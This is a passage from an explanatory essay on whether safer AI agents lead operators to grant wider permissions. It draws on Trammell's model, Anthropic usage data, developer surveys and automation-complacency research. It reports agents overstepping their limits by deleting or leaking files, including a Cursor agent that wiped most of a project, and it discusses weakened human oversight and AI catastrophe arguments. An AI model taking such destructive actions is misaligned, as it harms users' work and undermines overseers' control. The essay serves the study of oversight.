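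Safety work harms the actors who have a good alternative to the technology, because that alternative kept them away from it while it was less safe. Trammell gives the example of flying. If aeroplanes were as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would board one, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

For the operator of an AI agent, S is the agent's caution, C is the access granted, and k is the value of doing without the agent compared with suffering a severe harm. A profitable bank that manages well without agents has a high k, since it could lose its existing business if it leaked its customers' data. A start-up that will close next month unless agents finish its product has a k near zero. In the model, the bank grants no access until agents are quite careful, and its chance of avoiding disaster then declines from 100 percent. The start-up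 grants access from the beginning. The bank is still always safer than the start-up with the same agent, because a higher k means a smaller C.

This can happen even if operators don't become more tolerant of risk. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who knows an AI system's error on each task and delegates every task where that error falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is an error rate of 2 percent and a new version makes half as many errors on every task. Tasks on which the old version failed between 2 and 4 percent of the time now qualify. The user's standard hasn't changed, so the system still fails nearly 2 percent of the time on the riskiest tasks delegated.

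Trammell's figures are not forecasts. Few firms would knowingly accept a 63 percent chance of ruin, and most agent failures leave the operator in business. The direction of the result also depends on the survival formula, in which only the ratio of S to C matters. Trammell gets a similar result from another curve, under which survival settles at two-thirds when k is zero, but that curve also lets an actor use added safety to raise C without raising the risk. Some safety improvements don't allow this. If an agent became better at handling ordinary files but no better at handling a live database, its operator would be safer if it kept the old permissions and would gain little reason to connect the database.

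Timing also matters, because the actor in the model chooses C after seeing how safe the technology has become. If operators instead set permissions first and rarely revise them, a more careful agent reduces harm until the next revision. A company that reviews permissions once a year could have lower risk for most of that year. Because of this delay, a researcher who measures harm a month after an upgrade could wrongly conclude that operators don't compensate.

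Yan and colleagues reached a comparable result with a different method, simulating a supervisor who switches between working on a project personally, with AI assistance, and leaving it to an agent. A learning program searched for the policy that best balanced project quality, risk and human time. When the researchers halved how strongly one error triggered others, human control fell from 46.4 to 0.9 percent of the time on projects that started under the agent's control. The average number of incidents rose slightly, from 5.40 to 5.59, and the finished work was worse, but the supervisor still did better overall because the policy saved so much human time.

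Incidents that supervision could have prevented rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, a larger proportional increase than in the total. The total also includes about 4.8 incidents in both cases from a constant background rate of errors that supervision can't reduce. The simulation shows that withdrawing supervision from a safer agent can be a sensible choice that leaves incidents no lower. It provides little evidence of how often real supervisors do this, because the researchers chose the costs and effects of supervision themselves.

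### When wider access stops paying

Trammell's model assumes that pushing further always brings more benefit. If the benefits run out, the result eventually reverses. Suppose that no amount of access is worth more than 3 to the operator in the table. Up to S = 4 the limit has no effect, and survival falls to 47 percent. After that the operator has no reason to raise C, so all further caution reduces risk. Survival is 74 percent at S = 10, compared with 41 percent without the limit, and reaches 90 percent at S = 30. Trammell expects this initial fall and later recovery to be typical when benefits have a limit.

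Airliners have gone through both stages. Early improvements persuaded people to fly, which made crashes possible. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because airlines had little to gain from taking more risks as planes became safer. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers a few minutes and perhaps a little money. Racing drivers have far more to gain from taking risks, which fits the NASCAR results.

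Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because its danger keeps most people from using it. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, many more people might take it, and it could end up killing more people than alcohol does now. This thought experiment suggests that making something safer could increase total harm when people forgo a large benefit mainly out of fear.

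Some operators have few permissions left to grant. If a person's agent already sorts a small inbox without approval prompts, a more careful version will just make fewer mistakes. A software firm that still keeps agents away from its live systems may have much more room to widen permissions. Oddly, added caution should therefore do the most good for operators who were already reckless. Someone who has given an agent every password and switched off every prompt can't respond to a safer agent by loosening the rules further, though they can still give it more work.

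A reader of Trammell's analysis made a similar point about AI development as a whole, arguing that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" and that AI developers did not seem to be holding back much. Trammell largely agreed, but expected this to change as AI systems became both more useful and more dangerous. The limit on benefits can also move for operators. As agents become able to do more useful work on their own, wider permissions become more valuable, so an operator who had reached the old limit can again respond to a more careful agent by widening its permissions.

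### When operators misjudge safety

So far the operator has known exactly how careful the agent is. An operator who always believes the agent is twice as safe as it really is will choose C = 2S − k. With k at zero, survival is then about 14 percent instead of 37. Survival is still the same for every value of S, so a constant degree of overconfidence makes the operator less safe but doesn't change how useful further safety work is.

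Misjudging an improvement has a different effect. Suppose k is zero and the agent becomes twice as safe, but the operator believes it has become four times as safe. The operator quadruples C, so the ratio of C to S doubles and survival drops from 37 to 14 percent. If the agent instead becomes four times as safe and the operator notices only a doubling, C doubles, the ratio halves, and survival rises to 61 percent. If the operator doesn't notice the improvement at all, C stays the same and the full benefit remains, at least until the operator notices.

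*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide both whether to use an AI system and whether to check its output. Workers who overestimate the system delegate too much, and quality suffers in more situations. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, which reduces both the benefits of AI and the damage. So when people underestimate an agent, work it could have done safely takes a person longer or doesn't get done, and the harm identity doesn't include that loss.

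Uncertainty can have a similar effect to underestimation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also models users who delegate a task only when they are highly confident that the error is low, because one bad failure can outweigh many small successes. These users compensate less than the threshold rule suggests. They learn only from the tasks they delegate, so they grow more confident where they already use the system and stay unsure about everything else. An operator who trusted an agent with a live database because it had handled routine tasks well would not be delegating this cautiously.

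How much risk people take may depend on more than how safe a system is. In three experiments, Chen and Zhang (2025, *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*) varied how reliable an automated system was and how much of the work it did. Participants took more risk when the automation was more reliable, as Trammell's model would predict. But they took less risk when it did more of the work, apparently because they felt less in control. An operator could therefore take more risk as an agent proves reliable, but less as it takes over more of the work. The experiments involved automation in general rather than permissions for AI agents, so they don't show which effect would be larger for operators.

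### The "Climb to Armageddon" argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warned in 2023 that measures designed to make AI safer may accidentally increase overall risk. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turned a version of this worry into a formal argument that some safety measures do more harm than good.

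They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while one from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to hand her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
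3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If doing something will probably make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so their argument concerns far larger disasters than a deleted database. They also exempt most everyday safety measures, such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous one. But the structure of their argument also fits an agent whose operator keeps giving it more access. As in the levee effect, caution delays the first failure until L is large.

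The argument depends heavily on its first premise. A constant 1 percent chance of failure each year makes failure almost certain in the long run, but if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 2 percent. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write the checks and the switches that cut the power. Each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the one before, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI strengthened protection as fast as it strengthened the capacity for harm, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some failures, but Cappelen and colleagues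 offer no measurements to show that the failure rate can't keep falling.

Critics have replied mainly to related work. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argued that a companion paper, which claims that AI may well destroy humanity, does not show that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered partly that they were considering the risk of failure over thousands of years, when even a small constant risk adds up. A 0.1 percent chance each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. Few operators plan that far ahead, and an agent that a company replaces after two years may never have a severe failure.

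Each premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument is a separate claim that someone could reject, which answers a reader who asked, on a forum that carried the abstract, whether the argument simply assumed its conclusion. Another reader made a stronger objection, that the argument overlooks pausing, which many people concerned about AI regard as the central safety measure. A climber who stops at four feet and comes down doesn't need chalk, and an operator who stops widening permissions keeps L from rising. Cappelen and colleagues don't oppose stopping, though. They argue against measures that make it easier to continue, and they mention bans on some AI research as one policy their argument might support.

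The second premise depends on whether anything limits the damage. Cappelen and colleagues discuss fixing handles to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also let the climber catch herself on the way down. They accept that handles could be a great idea even if they lead her to climb higher. A backup that the agent can't delete may similarly limit the damage for an operator. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could contain a final AI catastrophe, and add that mitigation could make matters worse by spreading failures out over time. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while the average is 41 if failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 9. The arithmetic is right, but they give no reason to expect that mitigation usually spreads failures out.

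Danger also depends on how much people have learned by the time an AI system becomes powerful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the risk of moving to a more capable system from the risk of keeping a system in use, which accumulates each month. Developers who go more slowly reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spend longer there, so delay can reduce or increase total risk. Operators face a similar trade-off. Connecting an agent to a new system is risky because the operator doesn't yet know how the agent will behave there, and each month of use afterwards adds risk. A postponed failure is likely to be worse if the operator has only added access in the meantime, but this is less clear if the operator has also learned where the agent goes wrong.

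The third premise concerns only the first failure, whereas total harm includes all of them. In an invented example, an operator gives an agent more access each year, so the harm from a failure starts at 1 unit and doubles annually. A careless agent has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. If the operator carries on after every failure, the careless agent causes an expected harm of 31.5 units over six years and the careful one 6.3.

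Now suppose the operator permanently removes the agent after its first failure. Over five years the careful agent is still slightly better, with an expected loss of 2.2 units against 2.5. Over six years it is worse, with 4.1 against 3.0, because the careless agent usually fails early, when it has too little access to do much damage. The operator widens access at the same pace for both agents, so this reversal involves no risk compensation. It comes entirely from delaying the failure that would have led the operator to stop. Widening access faster for the careful agent would make the difference larger.

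Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. They concede that anyone who can save the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack would then fall on the town and be larger. They reply that AI differs if an early disaster makes later ones less likely, for instance by prompting better precautions. The argument therefore depends on small failures changing what people do.

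Research on "warning shots", limited AI disasters that alert people to the risk of larger ones, gives this some support. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that, other things being equal, warning shots are better early, because early ones are easier to control and leave more time to respond. It also predicts fewer of them as AI systems become more capable, whether or not the underlying problem has been solved. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of competition to build advanced AI, predicts that a warning shot won't slow competitors unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for damage. Likewise, an early failure would prevent no later harm if the operator restored a deleted test file but didn't change the agent's permissions.

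## Do people give agents more freedom because the agents behave better?

Trammell's model assumes that operators notice when an agent becomes safer and respond by granting it more access. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents at scale. Developers give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them, but it is much less clear that they do so because the agents behave better.

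### Anthropic's usage records

The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. On the API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, it could see only single tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message.

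Each Claude Code session consists of turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The first two rows of the table compare users with different amounts of experience, and the last two compare dates.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
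| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

"Longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest turns, a tiny share of uses, grew for a while but became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A long turn also isn't always unsupervised, because the user may be watching.

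Auto-approve and interruptions rose together, which Anthropic explains as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rise in auto-approve overstates how much oversight users have given up. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent), reasons that have little to do with danger.

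The rise from 20 to over 40 percent may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing from the start to let it act on its own. In that case, the percentage could rise even if few people changed their habits.

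Anthropic used Claude to judge 998,481 tool calls on its public API. It estimated that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73 percent had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take eight irreversible ones.

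On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 percent of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. An operator who set oversight according to danger might be expected to oversee complex tasks more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Neither explanation depends on people thinking the agent is more careful.

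Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in these estimates. They cover one company's models over a few months. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. In checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a customer might also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Agents that take many steps counted for more in the sample, and some of the riskiest actions seemed to be security tests rather than real work.

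Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 percent of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. But Anthropic did not report whether users who saw the agent stop more often later gave it more freedom, which is the more serious gap for the question of risk compensation.

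### What users put in their settings

Anthropic's August 2026 post gives more direct data on permissions, from June. By then, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rule approving some shell commands in advance. About 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. Sixty-two percent had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

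The share of users with their own rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. This share can rise even if users' trust doesn't, because a rule stays in place until someone deletes it. If 2 percent of the users without a rule write one each week and nobody deletes any, about 18 percent will have a rule after 10 weeks and 45 percent after 30 weeks, even though users are no more willing to write one at the end than at the beginning. The 62 percent figure has the same problem, because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once.

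The share of sessions that start with checks bypassed better reflects what people currently do, though it gives more weight to heavy users. It can't be compared with the February figures to find a trend, because those figures cover sessions on full auto-approve and are broken down by users' level of experience.

Some users may also have granted more permissions than they meant to. A developer who is tired of approving Python commands might write a rule that approves them automatically, without realising how much it allows. That developer would have widened the agent's permissions considerably without forming any opinion about its judgment.

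Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. If they approved prompts because they trusted the agent's judgment in general, we would expect them to reject fewer of its plans. The difference fits fatigue better, since a session contains many more prompts than plans. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, and most prompts are for harmless commands, so the two rates would probably differ even without fatigue.

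### Why smooth growth counts against a simple response to better models

The longest turns grew steadily through the autumn, including across the release of new models. Anthropic argues that if greater ability alone had caused the growth, their length would have jumped with each release. Similarly, if users had noticed at once that a new model was more careful and left it alone for longer, the growth should have come in jumps rather than steadily.

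The argument is weaker against a slow response. A user might need several weeks with a new model before trusting it, and that time would vary between users. The combined effect of several releases could then look like a smooth curve. So the evidence rules out a quick, general reaction to new models, but it does not rule out trust that builds gradually.

Gradual growth could also have other causes, such as a changing user base. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest turns were getting shorter. Anthropic thinks the newcomers may have changed the mix of sessions and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks, neither of which involves a change in the agent.

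A change in the mix of users can substantially shift the average auto-approval rate. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40 percent of their sessions and new users 20 percent. If an equal number of new users joins a group of experienced ones, and everyone runs the same number of sessions, the average falls from 40 to 30 percent without anyone changing a setting. It rises again as the newcomers gain experience. According to a later Anthropic report covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, so averages from different months describe different groups of users.

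The product's design also affects how much freedom agents get. Users who started under Claude Code's original default of manual approval had little room to tighten the rules, so almost any change they made to suit their own taste widened the agent's permissions. Anthropic has since changed the default, which removed most approval prompts for many users who had not chosen to remove them. Improvements to the software around the model can also lengthen runs, for example by letting the model recover from an error that used to stop it.

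A simpler explanation for the fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff is that the agent became more capable. Its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled in the same months. An agent that understands the job needs fewer corrections, and people seem to intervene mostly to correct it. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65 percent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interventions could therefore fall a long way without the agent becoming any more cautious.

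### What practitioners say about their reasons

Usage records don't show people's motives, but researchers can ask about them in surveys. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the practitioners in their survey about permissions. About 32 percent said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, and 57 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. One practitioner the researchers interviewed had grown more trusting as the tools matured. These answers are the most direct support for the idea that people give agents more freedom because the agents behave well.

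However, respondents more often mentioned the limits around the agent. About 82 percent were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81 percent when its access had clear bounds. An operator who loosens the rules may therefore be responding to better containment rather than a better agent. Even the 57 percent who mentioned trust may have been thinking of the vendor's reputation.

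Respondents also described something close to fatigue. A third of them said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another nearly gave up on review three hours before a deadline.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn. People are often poor judges of why they changed a habit, and the researchers did not ask respondents to link any particular change in permissions to a cause. Someone who became both more trusting and more tired of prompts in the same month would appear in both groups.

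Reliability came up in 66 percent of the 175 answers that Wu and colleagues analysed on what would earn agents more autonomy. This category covered getting the work right, checking it, fitting changes to the project and remembering its context, which mostly concern ability rather than caution. The researchers put requests for agents that ask instead of guessing in a separate category about openness, which appeared in 35 percent of answers. So people might still give a good deal of freedom to an agent that wrote better code but was no more careful with the live database.

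The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 percent, with the rest unexplained. This suggests that the autonomy developers give depends a good deal on their own habits or tolerance of risk, which a change in the agent might not affect. But the developers used different agents, and the survey did not measure how those agents behaved, so some of the variation between developers could be due to differences between their agents.

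If developers widened permissions as a considered response to safer agents, we might expect those who gave more autonomy to protect themselves in other ways. Wu and colleagues found no significant relationship between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations they tested. In 48 of 77 combinations of work and action, developers who gave more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. This looks more like a generally relaxed attitude than a deliberate exchange of one safeguard for another.

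Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also less careful. Among those aware of at least one such problem, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. If permissions depended on trust in agents' behaviour, learning of problems should have made people stricter. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People may give less weight to problems with someone else's agent than to their own agent's long record of working well. Developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether any of them became stricter after learning of the problems.

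### When people switch off the prompts and lose files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let this happen. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Auto-approve contributed to the problem in 80 of the reports.

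Zhong and colleagues attribute this mainly to fatigue. In their account, users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They also describe a motive separate from trust and fatigue, getting past a restriction that blocked the work. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. This user wanted to get one job done and may not have considered how careful the agent generally was.

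In 40 percent of the cases where the report made clear whether the files could be recovered, the user permanently lost some or all of them. Wider permissions can therefore lead to severe harm even when people grant them for reasons other than trust.

The collection doesn't reliably show how common each motive is. It contains no uneventful cases, so it leaves out people whose trust in an agent turned out to be justified. The researchers also inferred motives from what people posted. After losing a project, a user may prefer to blame too many prompts rather than admit having trusted the agent, although Summer Yue did admit it.

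### Trust that depends on the task

People can also trust the same agent with one action but not another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident, for five everyday tasks. The agent found a payment deadline in a folder, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

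The 20 students' wish that the agent ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was lower for the email, at 3.10, than for the other tasks, at 3.80 to 3.95. All 20 named the lack of confirmation before sending as a risk, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it but still believed it should have stopped for a final check.

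The students were much less worried about the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the task with the highest stakes. In that task the agent only gave an answer, which a student could verify before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want control, and that the important feature is probably that other people see the action and nobody can take it back. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways. The students also rated the agent's success on the email lowest, at 3.70, so some of their distrust may have come from the quality of the work.

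This suggests that a good record with files might not lead people to let an agent send email unchecked. If so, risk compensation would be small for the actions that are hardest to undo. But the students spent only about 45 minutes with an agent they had never used before, and they stated preferences instead of choosing settings they would then have to use. They might have felt differently after a month of approving emails that never needed changes.

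The two studies compared different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues that the kind of work made little difference. Testing, documentation and planning are part of a software project, where developers can often review and reverse a change, while sending an email is an action outside the project. Wu and colleagues also point out that many coding agents apply permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who wants stricter rules for one kind of work may find it easier to use the same rules for everything.

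### Experiments on beliefs and delegation

Experiments can separate causes better than surveys can, and some have tested parts of the causal chain. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's beliefs about an AI system affect which tasks they give it. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. In each of 30 rounds, they decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for trips and 90 percent for pictures, but participants didn't know this.

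Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more to it. Each 10-point increase in estimated accuracy was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of delegation. This supports the idea that people rely more on a system when they think better of it. But participants changed their estimates slowly, typically raising them by about 5 points when the evidence justified 10. Operators who learn at this rate would take time to respond to a more careful agent, which fits the smooth growth in Claude Code's run lengths. They would also be slow to lose confidence in an agent that had become worse.

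Participants' opinions of the AI also carried over between unrelated tasks. Those whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, although accuracy in one task was unrelated to accuracy in another. An operator might similarly let an agent's good record on routine work influence decisions about a live database. Together with the OpenClaw study, this suggests that people may become more confident in an agent's ability across tasks while still requiring approval for certain actions.

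The experiment can't show that better performance caused more delegation, because the AI's accuracy on each task never changed. If people delegated more picture questions than grammar questions, the reason could be the AI's record or the questions themselves. Participants also chose only who would answer a question. They did not give the AI standing permission to act, and it had no opportunity to be careful or reckless.

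Chen and Zhang varied the quality of a safety feature in the last of their three experiments on automation and risk. They had 51 students inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a little money, but a balloon that burst paid nothing. A warning might flash when the balloon reached roughly half its capacity, and the students knew in advance whether the chance of a warning was 20, 50 or 80 percent.

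Students pumped the surviving balloons an average of 32.5 times with the least reliable warnings, 34.6 times with the middle setting and 37.4 times with the most reliable warnings. The number of balloons that burst did not change significantly. Students apparently used the better protection to earn more rather than to lose fewer balloons, which is what a large offset would look like. However, the lack of a significant change does not prove that the numbers were equal. A warning halfway to the limit also told students how much further they could go, so pumping more may simply have been a good use of that information.

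This is the closest published experiment to a test of the hypothesis, because the same students faced all three levels of protection in random order. But the balloon task differs from setting an agent's permissions in one important way, which is that the warning system told students about a danger that existed anyway, whereas an agent is itself the source of the danger its operator is trying to judge.

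*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured permissions but kept the agent the same. Its 113 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. The study compared approval of each action, review by an automated system, and rules that participants wrote in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants who wrote rules mostly told the agent to ask, which postponed the decision. Since everyone saw the same seven excesses, the experiment can't show whether participants would have given a more restrained agent looser rules.

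### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how cautious an agent is and then measured what permissions people give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists closely related questions as open, including whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately and how their trust changes with experience.

A suitable test would give similar people the same tasks and randomly assign each person a more or a less cautious agent. The agents would have to be equally capable and fast, or people might give one more freedom for its skill or speed. The tasks could include the same hazards for everyone, such as a cleanup command that would also delete files outside the project. The careful agent would notice the hazard and limit the command, while the other would run it and delete some test files. Each person would use only one agent, because opinions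 of one would probably carry over to the other, as they did between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The groups would need to be large, because developers differ so much in the autonomy they grant.

Both agents should also interrupt equally often, so that researchers don't mistake people being tired of interruptions for trust. Another group could use a careful agent that asks more often, which would show how much this fatigue adds to the freedom people grant. Yet another group could use an agent that avoids hazards without mentioning them, to test whether people notice caution when the agent doesn't point it out.

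After a few weeks, everyone would set the agent's permissions for the next period, deciding which systems it could use, which actions needed approval and how long it could run alone. No settings should be preselected, since defaults influence what people choose. If 45 percent of people with the careful agent switched off approval, compared with 30 percent of the others, greater caution would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The other 30 percent of people with the careful agent would have switched it off anyway, whether because of experience, fatigue or the agent's usefulness. Staging a mistake later could test whether people tighten the rules again when they lose trust in an agent.

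To measure the offset, the researchers would also have to count harmful events after people had chosen their permissions. Suppose the less careful agent causes 20. The careful agent causes 5 in a group that must use the permissions chosen for the less careful one, and 11 in a group of the same size that chose its own. The careful agent would have prevented 15 events if permissions had stayed the same, but people's choices led to 6 more, so the offset is 6 out of 15, or 40 percent.

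Participants in such a test might grant permissions too freely, because they would lose little if an agent deleted files the researchers had invented. A few weeks would also be too short to observe anything like the levee effect. A company that makes agents could run a longer test by giving a randomly chosen half of its customers a more cautious version of the same model, then comparing the two groups' permission settings over the following year. The other half would keep the existing version, so no customer would receive a less careful agent than before.

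## Do people still catch a dangerous action when the agent rarely makes one?

An operator can keep every approval prompt and still lose protection if the person answering the prompts stops reading them. In the harm identity, this raises m, the chance that review misses a dangerous action. A more careful agent could cause this by itself, because it gives reviewers fewer dangerous actions to find. Exposure might then not fall, even if the operator never noticed the agent's caution or widened its permissions. Unlike the growing use of auto-approve, this change leaves no trace in settings files. Much of the evidence for it comes from factories, aircraft and cars.

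### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the early 1980s, automatic systems ran many chemical plants and aircraft most of the time, while a person watched for trouble. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this left people with work they could not do well. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks, and people stop watching an alarm that has worked for a long time. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

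Bainbridge also described a problem that would remain even if operators paid perfect attention. Plant managers install automatic control because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". A developer who approves commands in a programming language they barely know is in much the same position.

Unlike a dial in a control room, an approval prompt stops the software until someone answers it. A developer can't miss the prompt by looking away, but can answer it without reading it. Bainbridge's paper is also mostly argument, with few measurements of how much people miss.

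In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at the Catholic University of America measured this with a flight simulator. They had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. They warned participants that the software would miss some faults and that they had to catch those themselves. For one group, the software caught the same number throughout, either 14 or 9 out of 16, while for the other it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

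People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People with the constant software caught far fewer, and the difference was already significant in the second ten minutes. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for this reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that the complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. Developers who answer an agent's prompts usually have other work to do.

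However, people whose software caught 14 of 16 faults did no worse than people whose software caught 9. Complacency depended on whether the software was consistent, and its reliability made no measurable difference. This counts against the idea that a safer agent makes its reviewer less attentive, at least within the range the researchers tested. But even the better software missed one fault in eight, while nearly all of a careful agent's commands may be safe.

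### Rare targets

Experiments on visual search cover much rarer events. People typically look at pictures of luggage or medical scans and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon or a tumour. In several of these experiments, they missed about 10 percent of targets when targets were common and 30 to 40 percent when they were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards show the same effect, and describes it as hard to reduce.

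People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from other objects, but it made them much more inclined to say no target was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. A developer might therefore recognise a dangerous command at once if a colleague pointed to it, yet approve it among hundreds of safe ones.

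The shift was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An operator who approves a command and sees the work continue gets similar feedback each time. Caruso and colleagues may have overestimated the average shift, because smaller studies reported larger ones. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

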